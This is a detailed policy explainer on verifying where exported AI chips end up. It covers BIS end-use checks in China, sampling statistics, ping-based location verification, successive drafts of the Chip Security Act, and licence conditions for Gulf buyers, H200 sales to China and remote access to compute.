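By October 2022, China had not allowed a BIS check for more than two years, according to Kurland. China's pandemic border restrictions were in place for some of that time, but BIS was no longer willing to wait. On 7 October, the day BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips, its head of export enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, issued a memorandum setting two deadlines.

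Suppose BIS asks the Chinese government on 1 March to let it visit a laboratory in Wuhan, and the ministry does not arrange the visit. After 60 days, on 30 April, BIS may put the laboratory on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a completed check, on 29 June, BIS may move it to the Entity List, even if the laboratory was willing to receive the officer all along. Exporters then need a licence to sell it goods under US jurisdiction, and such licences are hard to get.

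That is hard on the laboratory, but it explains why the threat might work. BIS has little direct influence over a Chinese ministry, but a Chinese company about to lose its suppliers has a strong reason to complain to its own government, which may listen. BIS showed that it was serious by adding 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that same day, although it also removed nine, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. For parties already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

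Cooperation improved quickly. By December, the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, reported a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Kurland told the Senate that BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the year after the announcement. The inspector general's figures, which combine China and Hong Kong, rose from 62 selected checks in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the following year. In August 2023 the two governments also began exchanging information about export enforcement. American officials explained at the first meeting how they expected end-use checks to happen, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

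The end of pandemic restrictions may partly explain the change. But Estevez reported it within two months of the memorandum, when China was only beginning to lift the restrictions, so the threat probably mattered.

The threat of losing access to American technology did not work on Russian companies, and BIS moved every one on the Unverified List to the Entity List. By then, sweeping export controls had cut Russian buyers off from most advanced American technology, so they had little left to lose. The same problem would arise with a Chinese AI company that relies on smuggled chips. It has no lawful supply for BIS to cut off, and it would probably not have told BIS where the chips were. A company buying Nvidia's H200 chips under licence has much more reason to let an officer in.

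### What a random sample can find

An officer visiting a large data centre cannot examine every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal that a small share of them is missing. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are missing and the officer checks 300 inventory entries chosen at random. Each chip checked has a 99 per cent chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The officer therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

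The size of the stock hardly affects this result, provided it is much larger than the sample. Checking 300 chips works almost as well for a stock of a million as for one of 10,000. The share of chips missing matters far more. If a tenth were missing, checking 29 chips would give the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, but if only one in a thousand were missing, the officer would need to check about 3,000.

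The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The inventory lists every chip that the officer is supposed to account for.
- The officer chooses the sample at random, and the owner cannot predict or influence the choice.
- The officer can examine every selected chip and will recognise a missing or fake one.
- Nobody moves chips into the gaps before or during the inspection.
- The officer selects chips one by one, not in groups that are likely to go missing together.

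The last assumption is easy to break by accident. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers. An officer who opened 38 servers would see 304 chips but would have made only 38 independent picks. If 1 per cent of the servers were missing, the officer would have about a 32 per cent chance of detecting that any were missing.

End-use checks also differ from this model because BIS picks suspicious shipments rather than a random sample. BIS told the auditors that almost 20 per cent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had ended without a favourable rating. This supports its claim that the checks find problems, but it does not mean that a fifth of all trade is suspect.

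The inspector general stresses that BIS checks less than 1 per cent of exports. The share for China and Hong Kong was far smaller, at 174 checks out of nearly 1.8 million exports in fiscal year 2024. BIS has replied to a similar comparison that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. Even so, if 1 per cent of the exports to China and Hong Kong had been diverted and BIS had chosen 174 at random, it would have had about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted shipment, though it would have missed almost all of the roughly 18,000. Such a sample could help a treaty inspector find out whether violations are occurring, but it would be much less useful to an enforcement agency trying to stop each one.

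Advance notice undermines even a well-designed sample. With a few weeks' warning, an owner can borrow chips from another site or put out copies, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. BIS gives a foreign government 60 days to arrange a check, and a dishonest buyer can use that time to prepare. If 1 per cent of the chips have been replaced with copies and an officer recognises only one copy in ten, the chance that a sample of 300 will reveal the gap falls from 95 per cent to about 26 per cent. A larger sample does not help if the officer never recognises a copy.

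Officers can reduce this risk by arriving unannounced, choosing which machines to inspect once they are on site, and switching those machines on. They can also inspect several sites on the same day, so that the owner can't show them the same chips twice. These measures require more access than a host government like China's has usually given, and more staff than BIS has.

A false inventory can pass an inspection if the officer samples only the chips on the list. Suppose a company owns 12,000 chips but declares 10,000. The officer picks 300 from the declaration, finds all of them and reports no gap. Checking more of the declared chips would not reveal the other 2,000. The seller's records may reveal them if the company bought all 12,000 through ordinary channels.

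## Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification, which the White House asked agencies to explore, could fix two weaknesses of site visits. The chips' designer would supply the list of chips to look for, so an owner couldn't leave any off. A dummy chip would also fail the check because it lacks the real chip's secret key. Congress may soon require these checks for American AI chips abroad through the Chip Security Act. The act is on its way into the annual defence bill, but as of 4 December 2026 congressional leaders hadn't released the final wording.

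### How a timed signal bounds a chip's distance

In ping-based location verification, a computer at a known location sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of these computers, called landmark servers, in data centres around the world.

The chip holds a secret key, a long number that nobody else should know. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm that a message came from the holder of the secret key without revealing the secret. A check then has five steps:

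1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a digital signature on that number.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the landmark stops the clock.
4. The landmark tests the signature with the public key. If it matches, the reply came from something that holds this chip's key.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

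The random number has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could record an old reply and play it back from a machine next to the landmark.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The clock measures the trip out and back, so the sum is simple:

greatest distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 3,000 km in that time, and it has to make a round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

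Light moves more slowly in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal went by fibre the whole way, the chip is within about 1,000 km, and probably closer, because cables rarely run straight. A careful regulator would still rely on the 1,500 km figure, which is based on the speed of light in a vacuum and holds however the signal travels. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that an owner with access to private fibre could reply faster than ordinary internet traffic would suggest. A bound based on typical network speeds could then be wrong.

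Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature also adds 150 km to the upper bound on its distance, so engineers interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* want a security layer that signs the ping and returns it as soon as possible.

### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds instead, the bound grows to 6,000 km, which covers all of Southeast Asia and nearly all of China. The chip could be in Beijing, or it could be a few streets from the landmark, with its replies slowed by a congested network or deliberately delayed by its owner. As long as the key is secure, an owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

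Honest buyers can also fail the test if the landmark is too far away. Manila is about 2,400 km from Singapore, so a reply by fibre takes at least 24 milliseconds. The speed-of-light bound then places the chip only within 3,600 km of Singapore, a range that includes Shenzhen. A law-abiding data centre in Manila therefore could not use a Singapore landmark to prove that its chips are not in Shenzhen. With a landmark in Manila, a 2-millisecond reply would place the chip within 300 km of the city and rule Shenzhen out.

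Some chips don't reply to location checks at all. Suppose a million chips have gone abroad, and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them to China and disconnected them. If 1 per cent of the legitimately held chips also miss their check, because of repairs, a bad connection or a network that the owner keeps off the internet, the regulator has a list of about 15,000 unresponsive chips, two-thirds of which were not smuggled. Someone still has to investigate those chips in person, but that is far fewer than the full million.

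IAPS also suggests watching for changes in a chip's response time. If a chip has answered in 4 milliseconds every day for a year and now takes 30, it may have moved. The data centre may instead have changed its internet provider, so this, too, is a reason to ask questions but not proof that the chip moved.

A fast reply shows roughly where the chip is, but not who is using it. Finding one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Shenzhen would be good evidence of a violation, because the United States does not allow them into China, but an H200 there might be licensed.

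### Why researchers prefer pings

A GPS receiver would locate a chip to within 3 to 100 metres, according to IAPS, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timed signals. But an owner can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment, which makes the extra precision of little use for export enforcement. Satellite signals also often don't reach the inside of a data centre. Methods based on nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers are accurate to within 500 metres in most cities, but they rely on insecure infrastructure and would typically require an antenna on the chip.

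Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the wider comparison in a September 2026 CSET study. They judged each method by its verifiability (whether a regulator can confirm the result), accuracy (whether it places the chip closely enough), security (whether it is hard for an owner to cheat) and repeatability (whether someone can run the check again later).

The researchers reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough.

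To compare physical inspections with pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings did. Because this held in every scenario, the result doesn't depend on one lucky assumption, though a simulation can't confirm that smugglers would behave as modeled. The finding seems plausible, since an officer completes about three end-use checks a week, while a server can query thousands of chips in a minute.

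CSET recommends using pings to produce leads and sending officers to the places where chips have gone missing. BIS would at first let companies choose any method that met the criteria. After a testing period, it could require the methods that had worked or continue to let companies choose.

CSET wants one central body to handle reporting and know where every AI chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. If each new owner had to report on the chip, the last honest seller's duty to report would end when a smuggler bought it. The central body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. For the landmarks and the servers that collect results, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia checking its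 own customers. The operator would still answer to the US government, however, and a foreign government might not consider it any more neutral than BIS.

### How someone could defeat the check

IAPS and CSET both think pings would help. IAPS expects them to discourage most smugglers from trying to fake a location. CSET expects them to produce investigative leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention and that limit the method's net value. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the higher costs would deter.

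How well a location check resists tampering depends largely on who has the chip. A reseller who diverts a few servers may not be able to tamper with their security hardware, but a well-funded group working on the chip in a laboratory has more ways to try. IAPS acknowledges that skilled adversaries could still manipulate timed checks.

Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Someone who had the key could answer location checks from a permitted country while the chip was elsewhere. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method correctly recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests, but a working system would have to tell apart millions.

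IAPS proposes adding a central registry that lists each chip's serial number, buyer and location. It thinks this would make faking locations on a large scale impractical for nearly everyone except governments. That exception matters because a government might well be the smuggler's customer.

Disconnection is cruder and probably harder to prevent. A smuggler who never lets the chip reply doesn't need to fake anything. The chip will go on a list for not replying, but by then it may be thousands of kilometres from its last known address. The regulator can question the seller, which is useful against smuggling networks but doesn't recover the chip.

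### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only system could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but the two descriptions refer to rather different things.

The landmarks alone can cost more than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers over four years, so the lower figure makes sense only for a small network or one that uses existing servers. Using existing servers seems possible, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service.

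Neither sum includes the cost of the officers who would follow up the leads. CSET treats physical inspections as part of the system, and those cost far more per chip. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. They would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

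CBO's figure also doesn't cover the full cost of the bill. CBO left the companies' cost of adding location checks to licensed chips out of its assessment of mandates, because federal rules on unfunded mandates don't count conditions on an export licence as a mandate when nobody is entitled to a licence. It counted only the cost of answering the Commerce Department's requests for information, which it expected to stay under the threshold of $214 million a year.

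Even so, these amounts are small compared with the billions of dollars a single buyer can spend on servers. If location checks work reasonably well, cost is a weak argument against them.

### From a 2025 bill to the annual defence bill

Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as his co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

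U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) offered foreign buyers a possible benefit in return, with a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay. A July draft added a list of acceptable checks, beginning with on-site audits. Huizenga also drafted U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to put the act into the previous year's defence bill, but that attempt failed.

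On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the bill's supporters moved in July to add it to the new defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

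On 3 December, Tim Scott signalled his support for including the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that his was the final approval the sponsors needed and that leaders might release the combined defence bill within days.

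Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a very good chance of becoming law. But neither chamber had voted on the combined bill by 4 December, and negotiators could still change the act or drop it.

### What the June 2026 version requires

U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is Huizenga's rewrite of the act for the defence bill. It covers AI chips in the controlled categories, the computers that contain them, and close equivalents, if they are for data centres. It exempts ordinary central processors, network switches and chips sold for uses outside data centres.

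Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism", which is a broader term than it sounds. It could be:

- a periodic audit or inventory at the user's approved site
- a periodic statement, from an American company or another entity the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- a ping from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- some other method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern

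Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, count as countries of concern, and the Commerce Secretary can add more.

Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose the method that suits them. The June wording gives that choice to the Commerce Secretary, who may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Secretary could let companies choose, as CSET recommends for the testing period, but could also require pings in Malaysia and accept written statements in Britain.

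After the act becomes law, the Commerce Department has 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use and 270 days to propose regulations. The final rule and the requirement are both due within a year, so if the president signs the bill in late December 2026, checks would be compulsory by the end of 2027. After two years, the department must assess whether better mechanisms exist, and it then has up to two more years to require them.

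The sponsors originally wanted to move faster. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the first bill with the committee's text. Comparing both with the June amendment shows that the duties have become weaker as well as later:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms compulsory | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
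| Reporting a chip that fails its check | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | At the department's discretion |
| First assessment of better mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Requiring the better mechanisms | "Shall" | "May" | "May" |

The March version called for a final rule that "includes" a duty for companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it may lawfully be, but the June version says only that the rule "may include" this duty. The duty would also cover signs of tampering, and companies would get reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it. If the department left the duty out, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and have no standing obligation under the act to tell anyone.

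The basic requirement has softened too. The March text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls for it to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations. If the department recommended very little, it would not have to require much.

Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, also objects to the word "periodic" for audits, because predictable visits would give a dishonest owner time to prepare, as BIS's advance notice already does. The bill doesn't prevent the department from ordering surprise visits, but it doesn't require them.

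The June text would allow, but not require, the department to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a register of all exported chips and their current users, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. Rehman would make the register compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

### Chips abroad and chips at home

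The main duty applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a covered product "to or within a foreign country". A data centre in Virginia that buys chips from a factory in Taiwan therefore has no duty under it. The chips will need a mechanism if the owner later sells them to a company in Malaysia, and again if that company sells them to its neighbour.

The act's rules of interpretation repeat this limit, stating that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to covered products "in the United States". This does not forbid the department from tracking domestic chips under another law, but the Chip Security Act wouldn't provide the means. The register is also limited to exported chips.

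American companies also have an easier route abroad. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, may make the periodic statement that all chips are accounted for, and the wording doesn't prevent it from doing so for chips it operates itself. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the company "verifiably certifies" that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The department must also accept this method, but the text doesn't require an outside auditor.

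Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one run data centres side by side in Johor, with the same chips. The American company might send Washington a statement every six months. The Malaysian company could do the same only if the Secretary decided it was reliable, and otherwise it would have to accept pings or auditors. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since American prosecutors can reach the first company's executives and assets far more easily. But both sets of chips are in Malaysia, and the act gives the Malaysian government no right to see the results for either.

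The act requires the department to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, where it may need to be flexible. The department must also tell Congress whether it recommends looser export controls for countries whose chips have the mechanisms. This requirement is all that remains in the June text of the original promise of larger and quicker shipments. But CBO expects BIS to refuse more licences under the bill.

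### The industry's objections

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology group TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer. The association still opposed the mandates in March 2026, when it described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported.

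Huizenga's June version partly addresses these objections. The department would have to consult the industry and study feasibility and cost before issuing a rule. It could not treat the act as an order to require physical changes to hardware. This removes the most serious objection to the timetable, since a major change to a chip's design can take two or three years. IAPS thought software for location checks could be ready in as little as six months.

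Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that may be inside complicated networks, and that a chip's location means little without context. The first point is a better argument against live tracking than against pings, since a regulator who wants to know whether a chip has gone to China can check once a week. The article is right that location means little without context, and better technology won't change that.

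Another objection is that foreign customers may suspect that an American chip that reports its location could also report other things or be disabled remotely. Chinese authorities have raised security questions about Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't show which models the chip was training or what data it was processing. Supporters also note that chip companies already collect more revealing information from their customers' machines, such as power use and temperature.

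The reply is correct about the ping, which needs only a signature and a clock, but it is less convincing about the bill as a whole. CAIS Action Fund maintains that the act does not permit government surveillance, yet the June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where every exported AI chip is and who is using it. Some buyers would call that surveillance. Buyers who don't trust the United States would also have to rely on the designer's assurance that the software does only what it should, unless the designer let them examine the code.

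The June text of the Chip Security Act would neither require nor ban kill switches. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its security. (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The act also leaves the department's other enforcement powers as they are. The worry about kill switches has some basis, because IAPS had raised the possibility of disabling or slowing down chips whose location nobody could confirm.

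Distrust means lost sales for the chip companies. If enough buyers avoided tracked chips, Chinese designers such as Huawei could gain customers, and American officials would know less than they do now about where the world's AI chips are. The June text allows for this by letting the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing a waiver. A company's loss of some orders to Huawei probably wouldn't be enough to justify one.

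It is hard to say how many buyers would leave. Nvidia's best chips were still far ahead of anything made in China when Transformer examined the question in 2025. A data centre in Jakarta that wants the fastest chips will probably accept a weekly ping, but a government buyer that has a choice may not.

### What Nvidia says it can do

Nvidia's position matters most because its chips are the ones smugglers want. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The company has not endorsed the Chip Security Act.

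Nvidia already has much of the technology for location checks. The company has said that its processors can gather the kind of data a check needs, according to Transformer. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found from Nvidia's documents that the processors already contain the necessary key. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can show data-centre operators roughly where their chips are.

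Optional software suits an honest operator who wants to keep track of 50,000 processors in six countries, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. For enforcement, someone other than the owner would have to receive the results and notice when a chip never reported. The Chip Security Act could make both compulsory, which may explain why Nvidia can sell such a tool and still be wary of the bill.

Foster says Nvidia has been more forthcoming in private. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and reacted along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this". Eight months earlier, the association Nvidia belongs to had told Congress that the same measures might be infeasible.

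Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and his account is the only one. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. His account fits the other evidence, since the key is already in the chips and the H100 demonstration succeeded. But the representatives may have meant only that Nvidia could make its chips answer a ping, which is the easier part. Nobody has yet shown that a ping system would catch smugglers who have physical access to the chips and a strong reason to tamper with them. The testing period that CSET recommends could help settle this, especially if BIS paid engineers to try to cheat the system.

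## Licence conditions for foreign data centres and buyers

BIS relies mostly on licences to learn who is using a chip, which a ping cannot show. A company that wants American AI chips may have to name its customers, explain who owns them and describe the security of its building before it can receive any chips. The buyer consents to the check in the sense that it can refuse and go without the chips, but a company that needs the fastest chips has few other places to buy them.

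### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024, BIS opened its Validated End-User programme to foreign data centres. Companies approved under the programme do not need separate licences. Export Compliance Daily reported that the operator's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered similar bargains to much of the world. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS set a per-country quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

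Smaller orders required less paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed a single buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s. Another exception required a signed certification covering both the chips and cloud access. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first chips left, according to the legal-news site JD Supra.

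Large operators could seek a single approval covering several countries in return for closer supervision. Under conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an approved operator had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one of these countries to another. It also had to report plans for data centres in new countries, and BIS could respond by requiring a licence or adding conditions. An operator headquartered in one of America's closest allies could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside that group of allies.

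Nobody ever had to comply with these terms. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to meet most of them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month, after protests from industry and from American partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Particular confusion surrounded a rule from November 2023 that required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company would use them. Greenberg Traurig reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to issue guidance in May 2026 to clarify that this requirement was still in force. BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for those licences.

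### The Gulf approvals

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H200, so each company's allowance was larger than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country.

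The department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee. Its announcement did not set out the details of those requirements, such as how often the companies must report, whether American officials may enter the data centres, which customers may rent the chips, and what happens if a company breaks a condition. The figure of 35,000 was a limit on purchases and did not show how many chips had arrived.

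Some secrecy about licence conditions is normal, because American law generally treats the contents of a licence application as confidential and companies would be less candid with BIS if competitors could read their answers. But outsiders can't tell whether G42 and Humain accepted more intrusive checks than any published rule requires or only weak conditions. Other governments negotiating for chips therefore don't know what conditions Washington considers sufficient.

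The Gulf companies will also have to apply for new licences to buy more chips. The November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so BIS can revise the terms with each application.

### Nvidia's H200 and China

BIS was much more open about the conditions for selling the H200 to China. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the Blackwell chips promised to the Gulf do not.

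Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample of its own choosing. This is a check on the seller, since it would catch a faster chip shipped as an H200. Because testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. BIS may disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and exporters using it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a qualified replacement.

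The checks on the buyer are done through paperwork. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the buyer is a cloud company, it must explain how it screens its customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of everyone expected to rent the chips remotely who is located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this list could include nearly all its customers.

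The list tells BIS more than a site visit normally would. But the buyer supplies it and the seller passes it to BIS, and both want the sale to go ahead. BIS promises to confirm the relevant parts of each application routinely, by any method it considers appropriate, but it still depends on the Chinese ministry to arrange access for site visits.

The security conditions cover both the chips and the model weights trained on them. The exporter must describe the physical security of the buyer's site and, where a cloud company is involved, verify that nobody will transfer the weights to an undisclosed user or without BIS's authorisation. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They fit on a few hard drives, and neither a laboratory test done months earlier in the United States nor a location check could detect their transfer.

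The combined total processing performance (TPP) of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to users in the United States since its launch. For example, if Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American users, it could export up to 300,000. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users.

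To apply the limit, BIS needs to know how many H200s American users have received, and the exporter has to provide the figure. The US government therefore learns something about domestic computing power when it licenses exports to China. The figure is only a sales total for one product and does not show where the chips are or how they are being used. The rule gives China no right to see the figure, although the figure determines how many chips Chinese companies may have.

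The January rule also treated a Chinese company's foreign data centres more harshly than its domestic ones. BIS could review an application to send H200s to the company's site in Shanghai case by case, but it would presume denial for a site in Malaysia. This is odd for a system built on checks, since American officials can probably get into a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

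The licence conditions are public in detail, but there is no public count of deliveries to compare with the 50 per cent limit. The rule does not require BIS to publish how many chips it approves or how many arrive. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. Officials confirmed in July 2026, six months after the rule took effect, that shipments had begun. The total delivered also depends on Beijing's attitude to the purchases.

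### Renting chips under the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia without anyone exporting anything to China.

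The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by attaching the condition to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Wiley observes that the rule narrows the old position but does not overturn it, because it does not cover smaller amounts of rented computing power.

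"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. A customer would reach it with about 380 chips that were twice as fast. The threshold is less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so BIS has set it fairly low.

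A customer's compute counts towards the limit if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of the listed places, wherever the customer's own office is. The limit therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company but not the Shanghai branch of a French bank.

A headquarters test is easier to apply than a test of use, because a data centre operator can look up a customer's parent company but usually can't tell what the customer's computing jobs are for. But it doesn't distinguish between a Chinese hospital group analysing X-rays and a weapons laboratory. BIS makes one exception based on use, for the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

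A customer can also hide its parent company, so the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. Private companies therefore do much of the checking. They have to work out who owns or controls a newly registered firm in Dubai, for example, and may lose a large contract if they look too closely.

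#### A data centre outside Bangkok

Suppose a Thai company wants to fill a new data centre outside Bangkok with 2,000 H200s. Its supplier needs a licence to send them because Thailand is one of the five countries where BIS now requires one. The company describes its planned customers in the application. BIS then approves the sale on terms that allow foreign cloud customers but give no permission to exceed the remote-access limit.

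The company then signs up three customers, one after another:

| New customer | Chips rented | Running total that counts | Over 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI developer in Shanghai | 600 | 9,480,000 TPP | No |
| Shanghai branch of a French bank | 300 | 9,480,000 TPP | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | 200 | 12,640,000 TPP | Yes |

The third contract takes the total over the limit, even though it is the smallest and the customer is in Singapore. The Thai company needs a new licence before it gives that customer access. It doesn't matter that the chips arrived lawfully or that they will stay in the same racks.

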